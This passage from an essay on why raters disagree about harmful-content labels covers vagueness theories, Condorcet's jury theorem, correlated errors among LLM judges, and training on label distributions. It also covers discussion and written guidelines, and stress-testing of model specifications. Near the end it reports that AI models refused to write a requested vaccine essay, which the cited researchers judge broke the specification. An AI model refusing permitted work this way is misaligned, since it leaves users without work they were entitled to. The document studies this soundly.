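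The second step is too strong, because people can agree about an unclear case. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) reports that 82 of 100 raters took technological advancement to imply advancement in electronics, although technology can advance in other ways. Those 82 had presumably all thought of the same kind of technology. Raters might also share a habit of answering "harmless" when unsure, and then a borderline remark would get 100 matching labels. The conclusion still holds, since labels given out of habit wouldn't show that the remark is harmless, but the platform would wrongly record the case as clear.

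The raters of the satirical headline don't hesitate, but they disagree about which considerations should decide whether it is harmful. Another thousand labels would show how many people hold each view without giving either side a new reason. Likewise, counting the supporters at Gallie's imaginary championship would show only which team is most popular.

### Hidden answers and majority votes

An epistemicist thinks that "harmful" has a sharp boundary nobody can locate, so she can accept that labels don't settle whether the mild insult is harmful. Williamson thinks the boundary depends on how all speakers use the word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compares its unpredictability to that of the weather far in the future, which a butterfly's wings might alter. If the comparison holds, polling more speakers wouldn't locate the boundary, because nobody would know how to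 calculate it even from complete records of who said what.

If 51 of 101 raters call the mild insult "harmful", a majority vote gives the platform a label it can act on, but that label comes from the rule for counting votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether cutting one head off a two-headed man counts as decapitating him. A thousand voters could decide by majority that "decapitate" means "remove a head" rather than "make headless". The encyclopedia argues that this would only change the subject to something that sounds like decapitation. Fine, a supervaluationist, would call the voters' definition a permissible extension of the word. On either view, the voters learn nothing about the man by choosing a definition.

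The majority label also depends on who votes. Suppose every believer calls the satirical headline harmful and every outsider calls it harmless. The majority label will be "harmless" in a pool with 30% believers and "harmful" in a pool with 60%. Collecting more labels from each pool makes its result more certain but doesn't bring the two results closer together. The platform's recruitment policy therefore determines the label, possibly without anybody intending it to.

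### Condorcet's jury theorem

Someone who thinks, as Dworkin did, that moral questions have right answers can make a stronger case for majority votes. In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet proved a theorem about juries. If each juror is more likely than not to be right, and the jurors' errors are independent, then a larger jury is more likely to reach the correct verdict by majority, and the probability approaches 1 as the jury grows. For an odd number n of raters who are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

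P = the sum, over every k greater than n/2, of C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters from n. If each rater is right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right about 68% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

The same arithmetic turns a 60–40 division of opinion among raters into an almost certain majority label when there are 101 of them. In that example, 60% was the share of people who find a certain kind of joke harmful, whereas here it is the chance that a rater gets the right answer. The labels would look the same in both cases, so anyone using the theorem has to show on other grounds that the 60% measures accuracy.

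The theorem also fails in the other direction if p is below one half.

| Each rater's chance of being right | 1 rater | 5 raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every comment | 60% | 68% | 98% |
| 50% on every comment | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% on every comment | 40% | 32% | 2% |
| 70% on three comments in four, 30% on the fourth | 60% | 67% | 75% |

In the last row, raters are still right 60% of the time on average, but they tend to be wrong about the same comments. The fourth comment might be a coded insult that most raters don't recognise. With more raters, the majority becomes nearly certain to be right about the first three comments and wrong about the fourth, so its overall accuracy never rises above 75%.

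The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why this problem is hard to avoid. Jurors who vote in secret still share evidence, language and training, which makes their errors coincide. Their errors become independent if we consider each set of shared circumstances separately. But in some of those circumstances the evidence is misleading, and the typical juror is then more likely to be wrong than right. The entry therefore favors a version of the theorem in which larger groups do better but even an enormous group can be wrong.

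Survey statisticians use a simple formula to show how much shared error costs. If the errors of any two raters have an average correlation of ρ, then n raters are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 101 raters are worth about nine. With a correlation of 0.45, no number of raters is worth more than 2.2.

Language models used as raters are likely to make highly correlated errors. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models label ChaosNLI items. Judged by how often they matched a single correct label, the 32 models were worth about two independent votes, the same as nine models in an earlier analysis. A different panel of models labeled 1,000 items from Civil Comments. By a measure of how varied the models' errors were, that panel was worth 2.8 human raters, compared with 4.2 to 6.5 for the 32 models on the language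 tasks. In panels of five or seven models, replacing one or two of the strongest with weaker models that made different mistakes could improve both accuracy and the variety of errors.

The theorem applies only if there is a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. A supervaluationist, who thinks neither label is true of the mild insult, will say that no rater can be right about it 60% of the time. For the satire, it may be unclear which question the raters are answering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that voters in a presidential election may be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. Raters may likewise be judging whether the headline would hurt believers or whether it does them an injustice. The theorem could apply to the question about hurt, because a survey of believers would answer it.

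If there is a correct answer about the injustice, the platform still needs to know whether its raters are better than chance at finding it. It can test them on clear comments, as Nie and colleagues did with items on which more than 95% of earlier raters had agreed. Their raters' average accuracy on those items reached about 92%. But a high score on clear items doesn't show that raters can judge disputed ones, which have no answer key. The believers and the outsiders would probably both score well on polite threats.

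Statistical models that estimate a true label from raters' votes can hide this gap. Gruber and colleagues assume that each item belongs to one true class and that raters choose labels with fixed probabilities for each class. The assumption is reasonable for their data because the writer of each sentence pair was asked to make the second sentence follow from the first, contradict it or do neither. People who post comments are given no comparable instruction.

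Suppose a two-class version of this model assumes that raters call a truly harmful comment harmful 80% of the time and a truly harmless one harmful 20% of the time. If the two classes are equally likely before any votes, a vote of h "harmful" to s "harmless" makes the harmful class 4ʰ⁻ˢ times as probable as the harmless one. Three votes to two give odds of 4 to 1, 52 to 48 give 256 to 1, and 60 to 40 give about a trillion to one. The model becomes more certain as the labels accumulate because it has no class for comments that divide people. Gruber and colleagues note that assuming one true class is a way to weigh the evidence for each class and doesn't mean that reality has only one. A platform that feeds such estimates into a classifier could easily forget this.

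### When usage changes

New raters may agree on a case that divided earlier ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people leave the criteria for a word undeveloped where they see no need to decide. Content moderation creates that need. If platforms remove mild insults for ten years, people may come to call such remarks harmful without hesitation, and 90% of a new sample of raters might then label them harmful.

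As with other cases of concept creep, the new labels alone wouldn't show that the earlier raters were wrong. If the platform pools 100 labels from each period, it will record a 70–30 split, which matches neither group's judgments. If it dated the labels, it could notice the change and train on current usage.

### Whether a stable split proves vagueness

Disagreement that persists as raters are added is sometimes treated as a sign that a case has no clear answer. To test how far such disagreement persists, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, asked 50 people to judge each of about 500 sentence pairs on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". For each pair, they held back ten answers and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single cluster of answers and one that allowed several. When the models differed, the one allowing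 several clusters usually predicted the held-back answers better. In about 20% of the pairs, the second cluster had more than a fifth of the weight. Raters divided, for example, over whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski conclude that these divisions are not random noise. Random slips should produce one wide cluster, while two clusters suggest that people made the judgment in two different ways. But vagueness is only one possible cause of a stable division. The satire would divide every sample according to how many people believed it, and an insult in local slang would do the same according to how many people knew the slang.

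If raters all lack the same piece of information, a hundred of them can't settle the case any better than five. A stable split therefore shows only that this kind of rater, with this information, doesn't agree. A new kind of evidence may still settle the question. For example, repeating the older DNA tests could not distinguish identical twins, whose DNA is almost identical, but fingerprints could. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, geneticists should soon be able to distinguish twins by their small mutations.

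A stable split among labelers therefore adds little evidence that the mild insult is an absolute borderline case. The existing evidence is that nobody can think of any further fact to find out that would settle the case.

### The label distribution as the training target

If extra labels can't remove a division, a developer can train the model to predict it. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, argue that when raters legitimately disagree, the label distribution is the correct thing for a model to learn, and that treating it as a noisy estimate of one true label is a mistake. Classifiers already output probabilities, so the change is simple. For a comment that a share p of raters called harmful, training penalises a predicted probability q by

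−p log₂ q − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − q).

If p is 0.5, a prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit and a prediction of 0.9 has a loss of 1.74 bits, so the model learns to predict 0.5. If the developer replaces p with a majority label of "harmful", the losses become 1 bit and 0.15 bits, and training pushes the prediction towards 1.

Singh and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on ChaosNLI, texts rated for politeness, and hard-to-classify photographs. Training on distributions brought the predictions closer to the raters' shares on all three. They report an average improvement of 32%, but their detailed results show improvements of 32% for the photographs, 13% for ChaosNLI and 16% for politeness, an average of about 20%. Accuracy at predicting the majority label rose from 52% to 55% on ChaosNLI and didn't change significantly on the other two. They recommend collecting several labels per item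 by default for subjective judgments such as toxicity, although they tested no toxicity data.

Label smoothing, which mixes a fixed amount of uncertainty into every majority label, doesn't replace training on the share of raters who chose each label. Smoothing makes the model less confident about everything, so it can't teach the model which items divide people. Kohli tried five amounts of smoothing, and the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the raters' disagreement stayed between 0.45 and 0.49, about the same as with plain majority labels. Training on the raters' shares raised it to 0.64.

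A model trained on label distributions therefore predicts well what a random rater from the pool would say, and for both the mild insult and the satire it does this better than a model trained on majority labels. But judging whether the raters' disagreement is legitimate takes other evidence. If only the 30% of raters who recognise a coded insult call it harmful, the model learns to predict 0.3 because the other raters didn't understand the insult.

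The choice of pool still matters. A model trained on the pool with 30% believers would learn to give the satire 0.3, and a model trained on the pool with 60% would learn to give it 0.6. Neither distribution shows which pool the platform should have recruited.

The platform also has to decide what to do with the comment. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski would have the model pass on the whole distribution and let whoever uses it decide how to handle cases that divide people. For a platform, that decision means choosing a cut-off. If the model gives the mild insult and the satire 0.5 each, a cut-off of 0.4 removes both and a cut-off of 0.6 leaves both up.

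## What context, discussion and written definitions change

When every new group of raters splits in the same way, a platform can change what the raters know or what it asks them. It can show them the earlier messages, let them discuss the comment, or give them a written definition of harm. Each of these raises agreement on some comments, which may be because the raters have learned something about the comment or because they are now answering a different question.

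### Groups that could call a case irresolvable

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, used two tasks. In one, people judged whether a product review was sarcastic, and all 40 reviews had split five earlier raters three to two. In the other, they judged whether a sentence stated that a certain person had lived or died in a certain place, with a definition of the relation on the screen. The 316 participants worked through these steps over several hours:

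1. Each person labelled ten texts alone and highlighted the words that supported each label.
2. The software formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two about a text.
3. The group discussed the text in a chat, in two rounds an hour apart.
4. Each member privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable", and then picked the sources of the disagreement from a list.

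A case counted as resolved only if every group member chose the same one of the two labels. After some people dropped out, 206 groups of three and 102 groups of two remained. The paper doesn't give the share of all groups that resolved their case. Of the groups that began split two to one, about half ended on the majority's label, so at least that share resolved their case. The rest stayed divided or moved to the dissenter's label.

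Whether a group resolved a case was related to the sources of disagreement its members picked. In the paper's regression model, if everybody in a group called the case subjective, the odds of resolving it were about a ninth of what they were if nobody did. The same comparison gave a little under a quarter for a fuzzy definition and for contradictory evidence. Blaming missing context had no detectable effect. The sarcasm task was not significantly harder to resolve than the factual one, and its groups agreed slightly more often.

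However, people picked these sources after the discussion. A group that had just failed to agree might well have called its case subjective for that reason, so the answers may be of little use for predicting such failures. When people tried to predict disagreement before the discussion, they did somewhat better than chance on the factual task but not on sarcasm.

Groups in which one member did most of the writing also agreed more often, which could mean that the most persistent person won. But on sentences with a known answer, groups that agreed were more likely to be right when one member had done most of the writing, perhaps because that member had noticed something and explained it to the others. Discussion also made people's labels on these sentences more accurate, while looking at the sentences again or learning that others disagreed did not. Only about 25 people took part in each of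 those two comparisons.

Agreement within one group doesn't show that the group found a good reason for its label. The participants expected a bonus if they all chose the correct answer, so they had a reason to converge. Schaekermann and colleagues had up to 16 groups discuss each of the most divisive texts, and a platform could use the same design as a test. If 16 groups discuss the mild insult and eight settle on "harmful" and eight on "harmless", every group has agreed, but the label depended on who was in the group. If 15 of the 16 reach the same label after starting out divided, the discussion has probably brought out a reason that most people recognise once they hear it.

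### Hesitation and conflict

To tell a borderline case from a dispute, a platform has to know whether each rater finds the other's label acceptable. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) had raters mark the range of ratings they would accept on a scale, instead of a single point. A rater's hesitation is the width of her range, and conflict is higher the less the raters' ranges overlap. For raters A and B, Chen and Zhang take the share of A's range that B's range covers and subtract the width of B's range, which is about the overlap that chance would produce. They do the same from B's side, average the two results and reverse the sign.

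| Comment | Rater A's range | Rater B's range | Hesitation | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite threat | 0.8–1.0 | 0.8–1.0 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Mild insult | 0.3–0.7 | 0.3–0.7 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Satire | 0.8–1.0 | 0.0–0.2 | 0.2 | +0.2 |

On these invented ranges, the insult has the most hesitation and the satire has the most conflict. Chen and Zhang proposed adding context to comments with high hesitation and sending comments with high conflict to a discussion group, which writes a general guideline for similar cases.

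One experiment used 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, with about five raters per comment in each condition. Some raters saw only the comment, others also saw the message it replied to, and others got five guidelines that separate discussion groups had written. Context reduced hesitation by 25.7% for the 10% of comments with the most hesitation, and the guidelines reduced conflict by 11.2% for the 10% with the most conflict.

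A tenth of 50 comments is only five. Chen and Zhang also picked these comments for their extreme scores, which tend to fall on a second measurement even without a remedy. But the wrong remedy produced no significant fall on the same comments, so the right remedies probably had some effect. Still, most of the hesitation remained after the raters had seen the context. It may have come partly from vagueness and partly from other missing facts or a habit of marking wide ranges.

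Giving context for all 50 comments reduced hesitation but raised average conflict by 3.5%, a rise that did not meet the paper's threshold for statistical significance. Chen and Zhang suggest that, if the rise is real, context may have clarified the setting of a comment and exposed different views of what toxicity is. For example, two raters may hesitate over a harsh remark because they don't know what provoked it. Once both have read the insult that came before, one may firmly believe that provocation excuses the remark and the other that it doesn't.

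The opposite happened in a second task, in which people rated how similar two words are. Guidelines such as counting opposites as similar reduced conflict over the most contested pairs by 22.2% but increased hesitation. Chen and Zhang suspect that the guidelines gave raters more to consider.

Giving raters the toxicity guidelines for all the comments had no significant effect. One guideline, that remarks about policies rather than people aren't toxic, applies to few comments. Another is that condescending remarks are likely to be toxic, but raters who disagree about what is "toxic" can also disagree about what is "condescending".

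### Descriptive and prescriptive labelling

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that anyone who collects labels should decide in advance what a disagreement will mean. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own judgment, so a disagreement may show a real difference of belief. In prescriptive labelling, raters apply one belief that the organiser has written into guidelines, so a disagreement means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate. Röttger and colleagues think most datasets follow neither approach, so they don't record people's beliefs clearly or apply one belief consistently.

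In one study, 60 people labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, measures agreement corrected for chance.

| Group of 20 | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Control | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
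| Prescriptive | The same as the control group's | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not raise agreement, and the control group tended to disagree about the same posts as the descriptive group. The whole gain came from the detailed guidelines. This shows that people can follow detailed guidelines, but a different set might have produced equally high agreement on different labels. Suppose a platform's guidelines allow jokes about gods unless they urge people to act against believers. A believer who finds the temple headline harmful and an outsider who finds it harmless would both label it "allowed", and neither would have changed their mind. Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in writing a belief into guidelines, because people can then criticize it, which they can't do with raters' unstated views.

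Nobody can write guidelines for every case. The guidelines that Facebook's moderators used in 2021 were 300 pages long. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) describes criminal law as the most prescriptive setting and notes that experts can disagree even there.

Organisers can look for gaps in the instructions before labelling begins. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) gives the example of labelling whether a picture contains a dog, where the instructions may not cover wolves, wax models or toy dogs. In the paper's method, raters search the internet for pictures that the instructions don't clearly cover, and the organiser rules on some of them and adds the rulings to the instructions as examples. Across six image tasks, this made the labels more accurate, and rulings on unclear pictures helped more than examples chosen at random.

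"Accurate" here means that the labels matched what the organiser wanted, which depends on what the labels are for. Somebody training a self-driving car cares about animals the car must avoid, while an online shop may want a search for dogs to include toy dogs. Pradhan and colleagues point out that a majority vote identifies the most common reading of the instructions, which may not be the organiser's. They add that organisers may not have fully worked out what they want, in which case they are deciding it when they make the ruling.

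### Definitions too long for people

Berlin and Swanda (May 2026) argued in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* that a definition detailed enough to settle most boundary cases is too long for a person to keep in mind. Their definition of harassment has more than 300 lines of conditions, exceptions and worked examples. Three people and three language models from different companies applied such definitions to 392 conversations from a public safety benchmark, judging whether the user was trying to cause or obtain harm. The table shows how often each group of three was not unanimous.

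| Category | Three people, per 1,000 conversations | Three models, per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |

The models were unanimous more often in every category, but in a set of 392 conversations, the difference is about two conversations for harassment and about four for hate speech. Only the difference for non-violent crime is large, and part of it may come from a misunderstanding. Berlin and Swanda found that people often filed a conversation under one neighbouring category, such as financial harm, when they should have judged each category separately.

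Long definitions also made the models agree with one another more often. Two of the models disagreed on 24.1 of every 1,000 real chatbot conversations when given a one-paragraph definition of harassment, and on 1.0 when given the long definition.

Agreement under one definition doesn't carry over to another. Berlin and Swanda had a single model apply six definitions of non-violent crime, four of them published by other organisations, to the benchmark conversations. The labels differed on 209 to 587 conversations per 1,000, depending on which two definitions were compared. Two groups of three raters could therefore each be unanimous and still disagree about whether a conversation involves non-violent crime, because they were given different definitions.

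The long definitions still left some cases open. Berlin and Swanda examined a sample of the remaining disagreements among the three models and judged most of them genuinely ambiguous. The models cited different provisions, all of them real, and a person could settle such a case only by using a view from outside the document about how suspicious to be of the user. Berlin and Swanda had tried to write this view into the definitions by setting the level of caution to "high" or "moderate", but these words were also vague, and models that read the same word still decided the same case differently.

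### Searching for gaps in behaviour specifications

AI companies write documents called model specifications that set out how their chatbots should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for gaps in these documents by finding requests on which models disagree. They had language models write more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve its IT costs. Twelve models from four companies answered each request, and another model scored from 0 to 6 how far each answer favoured each value.

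Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the models' scores and treated 1.5 or more as high, a level just reached when half the models score 1 and the other half score 4. The models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 requests. But models from different companies may differ because the companies want different things, so it is more useful to compare models that share a specification.

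Zhang and colleagues tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification, the only detailed one that was public. Three models, one of them also among the five, read the specification and voted on whether each answer complied. All five broke it on the same request in 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and 5.1% of those that divided the OpenAI models most. Zhang and colleagues reason that when five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules are probably at fault. For instance, helping a user might break a rule about safety, while refusing breaks a rule about assuming good intentions. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that where principles conflict like this, raters and training algorithms have to choose between them, which gives them a lot of discretion.

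The three judges often disagreed. Their kappa was 0.42, far below the 0.78 of Röttger and colleagues' prescriptive group, although Zhang and colleagues had designed their cases to be hard. In one case, a parent asked a chatbot for a home-schooling science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the chatbot provided it. One judge found nothing wrong because the curriculum contained no false statements. Another thought that leaving out two established theories broke the rule about factual accuracy. Both had read the same document and the same answer, so their disagreement suggests that the document should clarify whether an omission can be inaccurate.

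Looking for disagreement among models can't reveal a mistake that they all make. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think these refusals violated the specification, which told models to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion.

Models can also agree because of their shared training. Berlin and Swanda warn that models from one family share biases, so their agreement doesn't show that a definition is clear. They therefore compared models from three companies, but even that may not be enough, since the 32 models that Li and colleagues tested on language tasks were equivalent to only about two independent votes. If every model has learned from similar text that jokes about religion are harmless, they will all read "harmful" in a definition that way, and nobody will notice that the definition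 doesn't cover such jokes.

### Whether a definition finds the answer or replaces the question

Suppose a rater hesitates over "See you on Friday" and then reads the earlier messages, which contain threats. She has discovered that the message is a threat, and the meaning of "threat" hasn't changed. Discussion can have the same effect if somebody points out a word that the others overlooked, and so can a written definition if the raters were unsure what the organiser was asking. In Schaekermann and colleagues' factual task, a participant reported that consulting the definition of "lived in" had made the answer clear.

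Suppose a platform rules that remarks belittling another user's intelligence count as harmful. All its raters will label the mild insult "harmful", but a rater can agree that the remark breaks the rule and still be unsure whether it harms anyone. Raters who have read the threats have no such doubt about "See you on Friday". The rule, like the vote on "decapitate", has replaced the original question with a different one.

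The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a further reason to keep the two questions apart. If a ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy", its owner doesn't know that it is seaworthy, and according to the entry he isn't free to believe that it is. An inspector could settle whether the ferry may sail by issuing a certificate based on exact measurements, but the owner still wouldn't know whether it was seaworthy in the ordinary sense.

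A rule that changes what "harm" means can still be simpler than another or fit existing use better. A list of swearwords is simple, but it fits existing use badly because it counts the polite threat as harmless. The rule about belittling remarks fits better because it changes few labels that people were sure of. Writing definitions can therefore involve some discovery. When one of Berlin and Swanda's reviewers rejects a ruling because the flagged remark is ordinary professional criticism, she may be correcting the document on a clear case, but when she rules on the mild insult, she has no clear answer to correct it against.

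The law often openly replaces a vague question with a precise one. An age limit can replace a judgment about maturity, though it doesn't identify the day a person becomes mature. Marmor (2018), in *Varieties of Vagueness in the Law*, defends such limits as inaccurate but reasonable because age is the main factor in maturity, though not the only one. Harm has no main factor that a program could measure. A limit on the number of insults in a comment, for example, would still allow polite threats.

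Lawmakers sometimes choose a vague rule on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* contrasts speed limits with rules against careless driving, which have to cover behaviour too varied for any single measurement. One drawback of vague rules, Marmor points out, is that litigants who are often in court, mostly large corporations, can predict how judges will apply them, while ordinary citizens can't. Similarly, a practised troll may learn what a platform's moderators will allow long before a newcomer does.

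The encyclopedia also discusses an English case from 1951 in which Mr Burr fitted iron wheels to a poultry shed and pulled it along a road. The law required vehicles to have pneumatic tyres. The appeal court decided that the shed counted as a vehicle because the law was meant to protect road surfaces. According to the entry, it would be absurd to settle the case by asking how English speakers are disposed to use "vehicle". The court had to work out what Parliament had prohibited, which meant considering the law's purpose and whether it was fair to convict somebody under unclear words.

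A platform can ask the same sort of question about the mild insult. If the purpose of its harm rule is to stop people from being driven out of discussions, it can check whether people who receive such remarks leave more often. The answer would be evidence about whether the rule should cover the remark, though it wouldn't show whether the remark is harmful in the ordinary sense. This works less well for the satire, because believers and outsiders may also disagree about the rule's purpose. Believers may want it to protect them from contempt, while outsiders may want it to leave room for criticism of religion.

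Raters may also need to know what their labels will lead to. *Line Drawing in the Dark* (2020) argues that jurors need further information, such as the sentence for each crime, to decide meaningfully whether a reckless act showed enough indifference to human life to be murder rather than manslaughter. Raters judging whether a comment is harmful are in a similar position if they don't know whether the platform will attach a warning, delete the comment or ban its author. Telling them would probably make their labels more consistent, but the labels would then record what they think the platform should do.

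Each of these changes to the question can be reasonable, but the label can mislead people if it keeps its old name. Berlin and Swanda note that the benchmark they used has no clear criteria for its categories, so developers who test their products on it adopt boundaries that they can't check. A dataset in which "harmful" means "against one platform's rules" could mislead its next users in the same way. The platform could call that label "breaks the rule on belittling remarks" and record separately whether each rater thought the comment was harmful.
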